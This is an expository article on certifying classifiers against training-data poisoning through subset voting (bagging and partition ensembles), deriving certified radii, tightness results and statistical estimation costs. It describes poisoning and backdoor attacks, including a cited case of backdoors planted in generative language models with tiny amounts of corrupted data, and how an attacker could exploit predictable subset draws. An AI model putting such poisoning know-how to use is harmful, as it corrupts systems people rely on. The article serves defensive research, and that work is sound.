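# Certified robustness to data poisoning by training on subsets and taking a majority vote

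## Data poisoning, subset voting and what a certificate states

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone changes the data a machine learning system learns from in order to change its later predictions. Most research on provable defences against it concerns classifiers, programs that assign an input, such as an email or a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. To build a modern classifier, developers collect training examples, each an input with its label (an email marked "spam", say), and run a training procedure that adjusts a model until its outputs mostly match the labels. They then use the model on test inputs, which were not in the training data.

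Training examples often come from strangers. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) points out that an attacker can add data to a system that learns from its users just by opening an account. In an example from *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020), an attacker flags legitimate messages as spam and spam as harmless until the spam filter lets a particular message through. Poisoning changes the training data, whereas evasion changes only the test input.

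### What attackers want, and what they can do

An indiscriminate attack aims to make the model fail in general. Steinhardt and colleagues raised the test error of a film review classifier from 12% to 23% by adding only 3% poisoned data, even though the defender removed outliers before training. A targeted attack aims at chosen test inputs, perhaps a single one, and may leave overall accuracy almost unchanged. In a backdoor attack, the poisoned examples teach the model to react to a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, which the attacker later adds to a test input. *Certified and Forensic Defenses against Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Hammoudeh, 2023) treats this change to the test input as the only difference between backdoors and other poisoning. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) cites work that planted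 backdoors by corrupting 0.01% of the training data, and other work that degraded a model's outputs with fewer than 100 poisoned samples.

A threat model sets out what the attacker can do. The usual one in this field assumes that the attacker knows the training data and the training procedure, and can give a changed example any content and any label. The only limit is that the attacker can change at most *r* of the *n* training examples. Some authors study weaker attackers, such as those who can change labels but not inputs.

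Early defences mostly tried to find and remove the poisoned examples, or to repair the model after training. Their designers tested them against the attacks known at the time, and Hammoudeh notes that attackers can often get around them with very little effort. Steinhardt and colleagues explain that the space of possible attacks is close to limitless, so a defence that succeeds against known attacks may still fail against a new one. They also show that an attacker can target the filter itself. On the task of telling handwritten 1s from 7s, an idealised filter that knew the true centre of each class kept the test error provably below 7%, even with 30% poisoned data added. A realistic filter has to estimate the centres from the data it receives, so the attacker could shift the estimates and drive the error to 40%.

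### The recipe

Subset voting limits the influence of poisoned examples instead of searching for them. Each model in a large group trains on a subset of the data, and examples outside that subset cannot influence it, so a few changed examples can influence only some of the models.

1. Draw *M* subsets of *s* examples each from the *n* training examples, with *s* much smaller than *n*.
2. Train one model on each subset. These are the base models, and the training procedure they have in common is the base learner.
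3. Give the test input to all *M* base models and let each vote for a class. The class with the most votes is the prediction of the ensemble, meaning the whole group of models.
4. Subtract the runner-up's votes from the winner's. The difference is the vote margin.
5. Work out how many base models *r* changed examples could reach, and assume the worst about each of them, namely that it moves its vote from the winner to the runner-up. The largest *r* at which the winner still wins is the certified radius.

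Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, illustrate the idea with three base models, of which only the third has a poisoned example in its subset. To add votes to this illustration, suppose the test input is a spam email and the three subsets share no examples. On clean data all three models vote "spam", a margin of three. The attacker then inserts one mislabelled email, which enters only the third subset. At worst the third model changes its vote, and the prediction is still "spam" by 2–1.

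The defender could have known this in advance, without knowing what the attacker would insert or where. Each model that changes sides reduces the margin by two votes, because the winner loses one and the runner-up gains one. With a margin of three, the winner stays ahead after one such change but not after two, so the certified radius is one insertion. This calculation requires separate subsets. If the same email had been in two of them, it alone could have changed the vote to 1–2. Subsets drawn at random do overlap, so the radius is instead calculated from the probability that a subset contains a changed example.

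### Certificates, certified accuracy and the size of an attack

A certificate of size *r* for a test input *x* is a proof that the ensemble's prediction *h(D, x)* would be the same if the training set *D* were replaced by any *D′* that differs from it by at most *r* changes. Rosenfeld and colleagues call this kind of guarantee pointwise because it applies to a single test input. The certified *r* may be large for an email on which the base models agree and zero for a borderline one.

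Researchers describe performance on a whole test set by the certified accuracy at *r*, which is the share of test inputs that the ensemble classifies correctly and whose certified radius is at least *r*. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images, Jia and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 91.1% at *r* = 100. This means that whatever an attacker does to 100 of the training images, the ensemble still classifies at least 91.1% of the test digits correctly, apart from a small chance of error that comes from estimating the margins. Levine and Feizi (2020) explain in *Deep Partition Aggregation* that the figure is conservative, because it is calculated as if the attacker could poison the dataset differently for each test input, using the full budget each time.

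A radius of 100 does not mean the same thing in every paper. Jia and colleagues measure the distance between two datasets as

max(|*D*|, |*D′*|) − |*D* ∩ *D′*|,

which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and modifications that turn one into the other. Modifying one example counts as one. Levine and Feizi use the symmetric difference, the number of examples that are in one dataset and not in the other. Under that count an insertion or a deletion is still one change, but modifying an example means removing the old version and adding the new one, which makes two. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they certify at least half of the test images against nine insertions or deletions. This covers only four modified images.

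The difference between the two conventions matters in the three-model vote. If the attacker modifies an email and the new version belongs in a different subset, the training data of two base models changes, and a 3–0 vote can become 1–2. The radius of one therefore holds for an insertion or a deletion but not for a modification. A radius of *r* by Jia and colleagues' count also holds for a symmetric difference of *r*, but a radius of *r* in symmetric difference guarantees the prediction against only *r*/2 modifications, rounded down.

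Other threat models limit the attacker further. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, allow no insertions or deletions. They bound the number of modified training examples and, separately, how much the attacker may change each example's features, its label and the test input. A certificate under such a model may look large because it excludes attacks that the simpler count would include.

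### Stability, correctness and data that is already poisoned

A certificate concerns the stability of a prediction and does not show that the prediction is right. In *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*, Rosenfeld (2020) writes that "if it's wrong, it would have been wrong anyways." He thinks this guarantee is more suitable than an average over the population for decisions such as granting a loan or parole, because an average would not tell a person what they want to know, which is that nobody tampered with the data to force that particular outcome.

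The guarantee is also measured from *D*, the dataset the defender actually trained on, which may already contain poison. Ghitu and Wicker stress that the vote-counting argument does not assume clean data. The distance between two datasets is the same in both directions, so if an attacker made at most *r* changes before training, the clean dataset is one of the *D′* that the certificate covers. The ensemble would therefore have made the same prediction without the attack.

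If the attacker changed more than *r* examples, the certificate is still true but no longer useful. An attacker who gets mislabelled emails into all three subsets in the example may get a 3–0 vote for "harmless", and the defender will then compute a radius of one around the attacker's answer. The defender can't detect this from the votes, and so needs some outside reason to believe that the attacker changed no more than *r* examples, such as a limit on how many each user can submit. The same applies to anything the base models take from elsewhere, such as features from a model pretrained on other data.

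The definition fixes *x*, which matters for backdoors. A certificate for a photograph of a stop sign does not cover the same photograph with a sticker on it. The defender can still compute a certificate for the photograph with the sticker when it arrives. That certificate guarantees that changing up to *r* training examples cannot have altered the ensemble's answer to this input, so an attacker within that budget cannot have planted the reaction to the sticker. It does not show whether an ensemble trained on clean data would have classified the sign with the sticker correctly, which is a question about evasion. Researchers also usually measure certified accuracy on test inputs without triggers, and the margins on inputs with triggers may be smaller, so the reported figure may not hold for those inputs. Rose and Oprea treat the altered test input as a separate part of the threat model for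 this reason, and add noise to both the test input and the training data to obtain a guarantee against both kinds of change.

### Where the method came from

Leo Breiman introduced bagging (bootstrap aggregating) in 1996, before there were any proofs about the voting scheme. Each base model trains on examples drawn at random with replacement, so the same example can appear more than once in a subset. The aim was better accuracy on new data, and large subsets work best for that. Levine and Feizi mention a recommendation from 2003 to give each model half of the training set. With subsets of that size, one poisoned example is in the training data of about half the models. If all those models change their votes, even a unanimous vote becomes a tie, so no robustness can be certified.

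Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2011), in *Bagging classifiers for fighting poisoning attacks in adversarial classification tasks*, proposed bagging as a defence for systems such as spam filters and intrusion detectors. They argued that poisoned examples are a kind of outlier. Earlier work had found that bagging reduces the influence of outliers, especially when it samples the most extreme examples less often. The defence was empirical, with no proven limit on what an attacker could achieve.

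The first proofs of robustness to poisoning used methods other than subset voting. Steinhardt and colleagues bounded the average test loss for a defender who removes outliers and then trains on the remaining data. Their bound is approximate and assumes that the training set is large enough for training and test loss to be close, and that removing outliers has little effect on the clean data. It is also a distributional guarantee, meaning that it covers average performance, so an attacker who targets a single test input can succeed without violating it.

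*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) starts from differential privacy, a property devised to protect the people in a dataset. A randomised learner has this property, with parameter ε, if changing one training item alters the probability that the learned model falls in any given set by a factor of at most *e*^ε. If a non-negative cost measures how far the learned model falls short of the attacker's goal, applying this limit *r* times shows that *r* changes cannot push the expected cost below *e*^(−*r*ε) times its original value. With ε = 0.1, this lower bound falls to about 37% of the original cost after ten changes and to less than 1% after fifty. In experiments, the attacks succeeded once they could poison enough items, but they reduced the cost by less than the bound allowed. Ma and colleagues suspected that the real protection was stronger than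 the theory could show.

Rosenfeld and colleagues gave the first pointwise certificate against poisoning. They adapted randomised smoothing, a defence against evasion that adds random noise to a test input many times and takes a majority vote over the answers. Their version puts the noise into the training labels, flipping each with probability *q*. For two classes, if *p* is the share of the vote that the winner receives, one form of their guarantee covers *r* flipped labels as long as

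*r* ≤ ln(4*p*(1 − *p*)) / (2(1 − 2*q*) ln(*q*/(1 − *q*))).

With *q* = 0.3, a vote share of 99% certifies a prediction against four label flips, and a share of 99.9% certifies it against eight. Training thousands of models on noisy labels would take too much computation, so the method uses a linear classifier simple enough to bound the vote by calculation. The certificate covers only changes to labels, but the argument behind it is more general, because a defender can randomise over whatever part of the training data needs protection.

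In 2020, two groups working at the same time varied which examples each base model trains on, which let them cover insertions and deletions as well as arbitrary modifications. Jia and colleagues kept Breiman's random draws with replacement, while Levine and Feizi used a fixed rule that sends each example to exactly one subset.

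## From vote margin to certificate when subsets are drawn at random

A defender who draws subsets of 500 with replacement from 50,000 training examples has 50,000^500 possible draws, a number with 2,350 digits. The proofs for random subsets start from an ideal ensemble that trains a base model on each possible draw and counts their votes. Nobody could build this ensemble, but in it a class's share of the vote is the probability that a base model trained on one random subset votes for that class. Let *p*₁ be the share of the winning class, *p*₂ the share of the runner-up, and *v* = *p*₁ − *p*₂ the vote margin, which is now a number between 0 and 1. We assume for now that the defender knows both shares exactly. In practice the defender has to estimate them from a limited number of models, which reduces the certified radius.

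### Subsets that miss every changed example

Suppose that the attacker modifies *r* of the *n* training examples, and that the defender draws subsets of *s* different examples, without replacement. A base model whose subset contains none of the *r* modified examples casts the same vote before and after the attack. (If the base learner uses random numbers, the model votes for each class with the same probability as before, and the argument still works.)

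There are C(*n*, *s*) ways to choose *s* examples out of *n*, and C(*n* − *r*, *s*) of them avoid all the modified ones. The probability that a subset is affected, meaning that it contains at least one modified example, is therefore

*a* = 1 − C(*n* − *r*, *s*) / C(*n*, *s*).

As in the three-model vote, the worst case is that every affected model moves from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the margin by 2*a*. So the prediction is certain to survive if

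*v* > 2*a*.

For example, with five training examples and subsets of two, there are ten possible subsets, and each example is in four of them. So *a* = 0.4 for one modification, and the margin has to exceed 0.8. If all ten models vote "spam", the attacker can at worst reduce the vote to 6–4. If only nine do, the margin is exactly 0.8, and the attacker may be able to force a 5–5 tie.

Rose and Oprea call it pessimistic to assume that one poisoned example compromises a base model. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, call the assumption conservative but reasonable, because the certificate places no restriction on the model and a single training example can have a large effect even on a model as simple as logistic regression.

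The argument comes from work on evasion. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) describes a defence against an attacker who alters a few pixels of a test image. The defence classifies the image many times, each time from a random selection of its pixels, and takes a vote. Selections that miss every altered pixel contribute the same amount to a class's probability before and after the attack. Selections that include an altered pixel contribute between 0 and *a*, the probability of drawing such a selection. No class's probability can therefore change by more than *a*. Levine and Feizi kept 45 of the 784 pixels in each MNIST image and could certify the median test image against changes to 8 pixels, for which *a* is about 0.38.

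This proof applies to any hidden items, not just pixels. In an appendix to *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi work out the same quantity for training labels. If each base model uses 50 of the 60,000 labels and the attacker flips 200, then *a* = 0.154, so the margin has to exceed 0.308.

Sampling with replacement gives a simpler formula. Each of the *s* draws misses the modified examples with probability 1 − *r*/*n*, independently of the other draws, so

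*a* = 1 − (1 − *r*/*n*)^*s*.

The required margin is slightly smaller with replacement than without, because a subset with repeats contains fewer distinct examples. The difference rarely matters. For *n* = 50,000, *s* = 500 and *r* = 22, the required margin is 0.395 with replacement and 0.397 without. Chen and colleagues compared both schemes with a third, in which each example enters a subset independently with probability *s*/*n*. With 13,007 training examples and subsets of 10, sampling without replacement required the largest margin and independent selection the smallest. With 50,000 examples and subsets of 1,000, the three required margins were nearly identical.

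### The theorem of Jia, Cao and Gong

The argument so far compares subsets position by position, which works only if the dataset keeps its size. Insertions and deletions change the size, which changes the probability of drawing even a subset made up entirely of untouched examples. Theorem 1 of Jia and colleagues covers these cases by comparing the probability of each possible subset before and after the change.

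Let the original dataset *D* have *n* examples and the poisoned dataset *D′* have *n′*. If *r* changes separate them, they have *u* = max(*n*, *n′*) − *r* examples in common. Because sampling is with replacement, a subset is strictly speaking a list of *s* examples, possibly with repeats. Every list that can come from *D* has probability 1/*n*^*s*, and every list that can come from *D′* has probability 1/*n′*^*s*. Jia and colleagues sort the lists into three regions:

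| Region | What the lists contain | Probability under *D* | Probability under *D′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed lists | At least one example that is only in *D* | 1 − (*u*/*n*)^*s* | 0 |
| New lists | At least one example that is only in *D′* | 0 | 1 − (*u*/*n′*)^*s* |
| Shared lists | Only examples that are in both | (*u*/*n*)^*s* | (*u*/*n′*)^*s* |

The defender knows the two vote shares under *D* but does not use information about which lists produced which votes. A certificate must therefore hold for every assignment of votes to lists that is consistent with *p*₁ and *p*₂, including the one that is worst for the winner under *D′*.

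The Neyman–Pearson lemma identifies the worst assignment. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published it in 1933 as a result about statistical tests that decide which of two probability distributions produced an observed sample. For a fixed rate of false alarms, the best test selects the samples whose probability under one distribution is highest relative to their probability under the other. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) used a similar argument in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* to certify image classifiers against evasion. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) explains that, in certification, the least robust model votes for the winning class on samples that are likely under the original input and unlikely under the altered one.

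In subset voting, these are the removed lists. They count towards *p*₁ under *D* and are worth nothing under *D′*, so in the worst case every removed list votes for the winner. The remainder of the winner's share, *p*₁ − (1 − (*u*/*n*)^*s*), has to come from shared lists. The probability of each shared list changes by the same factor, (*n*/*n′*)^*s*, when *D′* replaces *D*. The winner's share under *D′* is therefore at least

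*p*₁′ ≥ (*n*/*n′*)^*s* × (*p*₁ − 1 + (*u*/*n*)^*s*).

For the runner-up, the worst case runs the other way. All the new lists vote for it, which does not show up in *p*₂ because these lists have zero probability under *D*. All the votes it already had come from shared lists, so it loses none of them to the removed region. Its share under *D′* is at most

*p*₂′ ≤ 1 − (*u*/*n′*)^*s* + (*n*/*n′*)^*s* × *p*₂.

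The prediction holds if the lower bound for the winner exceeds the upper bound for the runner-up. Multiplying both sides by (*n′*/*n*)^*s* and rearranging gives the condition in the theorem:

*v* > 1 + (*n′*/*n*)^*s* − 2(*u*/*n*)^*s*.

The certified radius is the largest *r* for which this is true at every size *n′* from *n* − *r* to *n* + *r*. Jia and colleagues subtract two small rounding terms from the margin, because the probability of a region made of whole lists must be a multiple of 1/*n*^*s*. Chen and colleagues derive a condition without these terms and describe their certificate as tighter. But each term is less than 1/*n*^*s*, which is below 10^−2300 for subsets of 500 from 50,000 examples, so the improvement has no practical effect.

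### Modifying, deleting and inserting

If the attacker only modifies examples, then *n′* = *n* and *u* = *n* − *r*, and the condition reduces to the elementary bound, *v* > 2(1 − (1 − *r*/*n*)^*s*). In this case, the regions and the lemma only add a proof, given below, that this bound is the best possible.

Deletion is easier to withstand. With *n′* = *u* = *n* − *r*, the condition becomes *v* > 1 − (1 − *r*/*n*)^*s*, so the margin has to exceed only *a* instead of 2*a*. The winner may still lose every vote from lists that contained a deleted example, but deletion creates no new lists from which the runner-up could gain votes.

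Insertion keeps all the old lists but makes each of them less likely. The old margin is multiplied by (*n*/(*n* + *r*))^*s*, and in the worst case every new list produces a vote for the runner-up. With *n′* = *n* + *r* and *u* = *n*, the condition becomes *v* > (1 + *r*/*n*)^*s* − 1.

Solving each condition for *r* gives the three corollaries of Jia and colleagues. The radius is the largest whole number below the bound. The last two columns contain the radii for *n* = 50,000 and a margin of 0.4:

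| Attack | *r* must be less than | Radius at *s* = 500 | Radius at *s* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modification | *n*(1 − (1 − *v*/2)^(1/*s*)) | 22 | 111 |
| Insertion | *n*((1 + *v*)^(1/*s*) − 1) | 33 | 168 |
| Deletion | *n*(1 − (1 − *v*)^(1/*s*)) | 51 | 254 |

A defender who can rule out some kinds of attack may therefore use a larger radius, as Chen and colleagues also point out. If outsiders can add new examples but cannot change existing ones, the prediction in the *s* = 500 column is safe against 33 added examples, compared with 22 modified ones.

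The 22 modifications give a symmetric difference of 44, but the certificate does not cover every dataset at that distance because the theorem allows only 33 insertions.

If the ideal ensemble is unanimous, then *v* = 1 and the bound for deletions is *n*, so the certificate covers the deletion of all but one of the training examples. This is surprising but correct, because every list that the defender can draw from the remaining data could also have been drawn before the deletion, when every possible list produced a vote for the winner.

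An attacker may of course mix the three. Jia and colleagues prove that *n′* = *n* is the worst size for the defender as long as

*r* ≤ *n*(1 − (1/2)^(1/(*s* − 1))).

The modification bound at a unanimous vote is *n*(1 − (1/2)^(1/*s*)), which is slightly smaller. So modifications are the worst case for any *r* small enough to certify against them, and the radius for arbitrary mixtures equals the radius for modifications alone. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Jia and colleagues found that the certified accuracy curves for modifications and for all attacks coincided, and the curve for deletions was the highest.

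### Worked radii and the ceiling

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and Jia and colleagues use subsets of 500 by default. Suppose the winner gets 70% of the vote and the runner-up 30%, a margin *v* of 0.4. Then 1 − *v*/2 = 0.8, and the 500th root of 0.8 is 0.999554. Subtracting this from 1 and multiplying by 50,000 gives 22.3, so the radius is 22. Substituting back into the condition confirms this. Certifying against 22 modified images requires a margin of 0.395, while certifying against 23 requires 0.411, more than the vote's 0.4.

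With subsets of 100, the same margin gives 50,000 × (1 − 0.8^(1/100)) = 111.4, so the radius is 111. Sampling without replacement gives the same two radii.

A simpler formula makes the pattern visible. The *s*-th root of a number *x* is *e*^(ln(*x*)/*s*), and for large *s* this is close to 1 + ln(*x*)/*s*. Putting *x* = 1 − *v*/2 into the modification bound gives

*r* ≈ (*n*/*s*) × (−ln(1 − *v*/2)).

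A random subset contains *rs*/*n* modified examples on average, and the probability that it contains none is about *e*^(−*rs*/*n*). The certificate reaches its limit when this probability falls to 1 − *v*/2. For a margin of 0.4, this happens when *rs*/*n* is about −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.223, so the approximation gives a limit on *r* of 22.3 for subsets of 500 and 111.6 for subsets of 100.

The radius is thus nearly proportional to *n*/*s*. With ten times as much data and the same subset size and margin, the radius rises from 22 to 223, but the certificate still covers about 0.045% of the training data. The share of the data that an attacker may control depends only on the subset size and the margin.

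These are the radii against modification for other margins, again with 50,000 training examples:

| Vote margin *v* | −ln(1 − *v*/2) | Radius at *s* = 500 | Radius at *s* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.105 | 10 | 52 |
| 0.4 | 0.223 | 22 | 111 |
| 0.6 | 0.357 | 35 | 178 |
| 0.8 | 0.511 | 51 | 254 |
| 1.0 | 0.693 | 69 | 345 |

Reading along a row makes small subsets look better than they are, because it holds the vote margin fixed. Models trained on less data are usually less accurate and agree less often, so reducing *s* tends to shrink the margin, which moves the defender up the table as well as to the right.

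When every base model votes for the same class, the radius reaches its maximum of about 0.69 *n*/*s* (bottom row), where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. At that radius, half of all subsets contain a modified example, so in the worst case the attacker controls half of the votes and can force a tie. Smaller subsets or more training data raise this limit, but more accurate base models do not. The limit is 0.14% of the training data for subsets of 500 examples and 0.69% for subsets of 100.

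Jia and colleagues obtained a certified accuracy of 91.1% on MNIST at *r* = 100, using subsets of 100 from the 60,000 training images. By the same arithmetic, a test image counts towards the 91.1% if the ensemble classifies it correctly with a margin above 0.307, a vote of roughly 65 to 35 if only two classes receive votes. A unanimous vote in the same ensemble would give a radius of 414.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that every defence has a ceiling of the same form as this one's, which is proportional to *n*/*s*. Suppose the most data-efficient learner needs *s*₀ clean examples to classify a given test input correctly. The conjecture is that no defence can then guarantee the correct answer against more than a constant times *n*/*s*₀ poisoned examples. If this is true, an ensemble that gets large margins from subsets not much bigger than *s*₀ is within a constant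 factor of the best possible defence. The constant could still be large enough to matter in practice, and an ordinary base learner may need many more examples than the most efficient one.

### Why no larger radius follows from the same two shares

Jia and colleagues' second theorem shows that the certified radius is tight, meaning that no larger radius can be proved from *p*₁ and *p*₂ alone. For every *r* above the certified radius, there exist a base learner whose ensemble has these shares on *D* and a poisoned dataset *D′* at distance *r* on which the original winner loses or ties.

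The proof constructs the learner explicitly. It turns the worst-case assignment from Theorem 1 into a rule that looks at which region a subset belongs to and returns a fixed class. Take a spam filter with 50,000 training emails, subsets of 500, and a test email that the ensemble classifies as spam by 70% to 30%. The certified radius is 22. Now let the attacker replace 23 emails, and let the base learner behave as follows:

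| Subset | Vote | Share under *D* | Share under *D′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the original version of a replaced email | Spam | 0.2055 | 0 |
| Contains a replacement email | Harmless | 0 | 0.2055 |
| Contains only untouched emails, part one | Spam | 0.4945 | 0.4945 |
| Contains only untouched emails, part two | Harmless | 0.3000 | 0.3000 |

On the original data, "spam" gets 0.2055 + 0.4945 = 0.7 of the vote and "harmless" gets 0.3, the shares the defender observed. On the poisoned data, "spam" keeps 0.4945 and "harmless" wins with 0.5055. If the attacker replaces 22 emails instead, the most the certificate covers, and the learner follows the same plan, "spam" still wins by 0.5025 to 0.4975, so the certificate's limit is also the most replacements this learner can withstand.

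With more than two classes, the construction must distribute the remaining votes so that no other class overtakes the runner-up on the original data. The theorem therefore assumes that *p*₁ + *p*₂ ≤ 1 and *p*₁ + (*c* − 1)*p*₂ ≥ 1, where *c* is the number of classes. Exact vote shares always satisfy both conditions, since they add up to 1 and no other class has more than *p*₂. The conditions are needed because Jia and colleagues state the theorem for a lower bound on *p*₁ and an upper bound on *p*₂, which may violate them. The theorem also sets the rounding terms to zero.

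Rose and Oprea derive the same condition from the distance between the distributions of random subsets drawn from *D* and *D′*. They use a family of distances that includes total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. For modifications, the total variation distance is exactly *a*, provided that all the training examples are distinct and that the replacements differ from one another and from every original example. Under this additional assumption, a margin above 2*a* is both necessary and sufficient for a certificate based on the two shares.

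Duplicates can break the proviso. Suppose the training data contains the same email twice and the attacker replaces one copy. To the learner, a subset with the replaced copy is the same as a subset with the surviving copy, so it can't give the two subsets different votes, even though the worst case may require them. The certificate is still valid, but it may no longer be tight.

Tightness means that no larger certificate would hold for every possible base learner. It does not show that replacing 23 emails would defeat a spam filter built from neural networks, or that an attacker could find the right 23. The learner in the table is a lookup rule written with advance knowledge of the test email, the original data and the poisoned data. It always votes for the attacker's label when a subset of 500 emails contains even one replacement, and its "spam" votes on the original data come from precisely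 those subsets that the attacker will change.

Cohen and colleagues also proved a tight bound, for randomised smoothing of images with Gaussian noise, but their worst-case base model is less artificial. It is a linear classifier, one of the most common models in machine learning, and for a two-class linear classifier their certificate gives the true distance at which the prediction changes. The tightness theorem for bagging does not show that its certificate is exact for any learner in ordinary use.

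To certify more than the theorem allows, a defender needs information beyond the two shares, such as which subsets produced which votes or how sensitive a base model is to changes in its training data. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses the second kind of information for label-flipping attacks. It replaces the assumption that one flip can change a model's vote with white-box knowledge of the base models.

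## Estimating the margin from a finite number of models

Nobody can count the votes of the ideal ensemble, so Jia and colleagues train *M* base models on independently drawn subsets and treat their votes as a sample of the ideal ensemble's votes. This sample has some error, so a label that wins 700 of 1,000 votes may have a true share other than 0.7. The defender therefore needs a lower bound on *p*₁ and an upper bound on *p*₂. If both bounds hold, the true margin is at least the difference between them, and a radius calculated from that difference is safe.

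### The CERTIFY algorithm

The procedure, which Jia and colleagues call CERTIFY, handles a whole batch of *t* test inputs and has a total error allowance α.

1. Draw *M* subsets and train one base model on each. The same *M* models serve all the test inputs.
2. For each test input, count the votes for each class. The class with the most votes is the candidate prediction, and a random choice settles ties.
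3. Calculate a lower bound *L* on the candidate's share of the ideal vote and an upper bound on the share of every other class. Call the largest of these upper bounds *U*.
4. If *L* is not greater than *U*, abstain, which means giving neither a prediction nor a radius.
5. Otherwise, use *L* − *U* as the vote margin in the condition of Theorem 1 and find the largest *r* that satisfies it.

The bounds in step 3 come from a method that Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934. The subsets are independent, so the number of votes for a class follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in *M* tosses of a biased coin. The lower bound *L* is the vote share at which a count at least as high as the observed one would have only a small probability ζ. For a unanimous vote, *L*^*M* = ζ. In general, for a class with *N* votes, the lower bound is the ζ-quantile of the beta distribution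 with parameters *N* and *M* − *N* + 1, and the upper bound is the (1 − ζ)-quantile with parameters *N* + 1 and *M* − *N*. These are the standard formulas, which Rose and Oprea also use. Jia and colleagues print the upper bound with parameters *N* and *M* − *N* + 1, which is undefined for a class with no votes.

Each test input needs one bound per class, so *t* test inputs and *c* classes require *ct* bounds. CERTIFY divides the allowed failure probability α equally among them, giving each ζ = α/(*ct*). This is the Bonferroni correction. It works because the probability that at least one bound fails is at most the sum of the individual failure probabilities, even if the failures are related. They are related here because an unlucky draw of subsets can distort the votes on many test inputs at once.

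Step 5 uses binary search over the possible radii. For each radius *r* it tries, the algorithm must find the dataset size *n′* that is worst for the defender, and Jia and colleagues show that it needs to check at most two sizes. The closed formula for modifications gives the same answer as the search, because modifications are the worst case for every *r* that can be certified.

An abstention counts as an error in the certified accuracy. Rosenfeld and colleagues wanted to measure their classifier's accuracy without an attack, so their label-flipping defence always predicts a class instead of abstaining, and gives the prediction a radius of zero if the bound is too weak.

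### What the failure probability covers

Jia and colleagues' third theorem states that the probability of an incorrect radius for at least one of the *t* test inputs is at most α. This does not mean that a fraction α of the certificates is wrong. With α = 0.001, a defender who repeated the whole procedure with new subsets each time would get a completely correct set of certificates at least 999 times in 1,000.

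The theorem concerns the ideal ensemble, not the *M* models the defender trained. Suppose 700 of 1,000 models vote "spam" and the true share is 0.6145, the lowest value the bound allows in the example below. With 50,000 training emails and subsets of 100, the certified radius is 60. After the worst possible 60 modifications, the true share would be 0.501, so the ideal ensemble would still answer "spam". But 1,000 newly trained models would split almost evenly, and CERTIFY would almost certainly abstain.

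The theorem also assumes that the dataset is fixed before the subsets are drawn. An attacker who can predict the random numbers can poison the positions in the dataset that will be drawn most often. In the same example, an average email is in two of the 1,000 subsets, but a few dozen emails are in eight or more. Sixty emails picked without knowledge of the draw are in the training subsets of about 113 models, while the 60 most frequently drawn are in those of more than three times as many. The defender should therefore draw the subsets after collecting the data, using random numbers that outsiders cannot guess.

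A similar problem arises if the attacker chooses the test input after seeing how the trained models vote, because the correction covers only the *t* inputs in the batch. A spam filter in daily use has no fixed *t*, so its operator must either divide α over more and more emails or accept a growing probability that some certificate is wrong. Ensembles that use a fixed partition avoid these problems because their certificates are computed from exact vote counts, not estimates.

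### How much radius the estimate costs

With the MNIST and CIFAR-10 settings of 10,000 test inputs, 10 classes and α = 0.001, each bound may fail with probability 0.001/100,000 = 10^−8. If all 1,000 models agree, the lower bound is the 1,000th root of 10^−8, or 0.9817. The upper bound for every other class is 0.0183, so the margin is 0.963 instead of 1.

If the vote is 700 to 300, the bounds are 0.6145 and 0.3855, and the margin falls from 0.4 to 0.229. For *n* = 50,000 and *s* = 100, this reduces the radius from 111 to 60. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of models:

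| Base models *M* | *L*, unanimous vote | Radius | *L*, 70% to 30% | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.8318 | 201 | below 0.5 | abstains |
| 1,000 | 0.9817 | 327 | 0.6145 | 60 |
| 10,000 | 0.9982 | 343 | 0.6738 | 95 |
| Exact shares | 1 | 345 | 0.7 | 111 |

Estimating the margin from 1,000 models reduces the radius by 5% for a unanimous vote and by almost half for a 70–30 vote. The reduction is larger for close votes because counts near the middle of the range vary more from one draw to the next, and because the margins are smaller to begin with. When the vote is between two classes, CERTIFY abstains unless the winner has at least 590 of the 1,000 votes.

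Much of the loss in the 70–30 case would occur even with a single test input. Each bound could then fail with probability 10^−4, and the radius would be 77. Extending the guarantee to 10,000 inputs lowers the radius to 60. A larger α helps very little, because the gap between the bound and the observed share grows slowly as the permitted error shrinks. Raising α tenfold to 0.01 increases the radius only to 64.

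Training more models narrows the gap between the estimated and the true share, but only with the square root of *M*, so ten times as many models make the gap roughly three times smaller. Rose and Oprea, who still used this estimation method in 2026, trained 10,000 base models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, and list the need to train thousands of models as a limitation. However, each model takes little compute to train. A thousand subsets of 100 examples contain 100,000 examples in total, twice the size of CIFAR-10's training set, and the models can be trained in parallel.

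Better statistics could recover some of the loss. According to *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024), Clopper–Pearson bounds are conservative, which means they fail less often than ζ permits. The paper gives an optimal replacement that uses an extra random number, but with 1,000 models this improves the bound by less than one additional vote would. It also proposes confidence sequences, bounds that remain valid however often the user checks them, so sampling can stop as soon as the answer is clear. In subset voting, each sample is a trained model that votes on every test input, so the inputs with close votes would determine how long training had to continue.

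### Experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10

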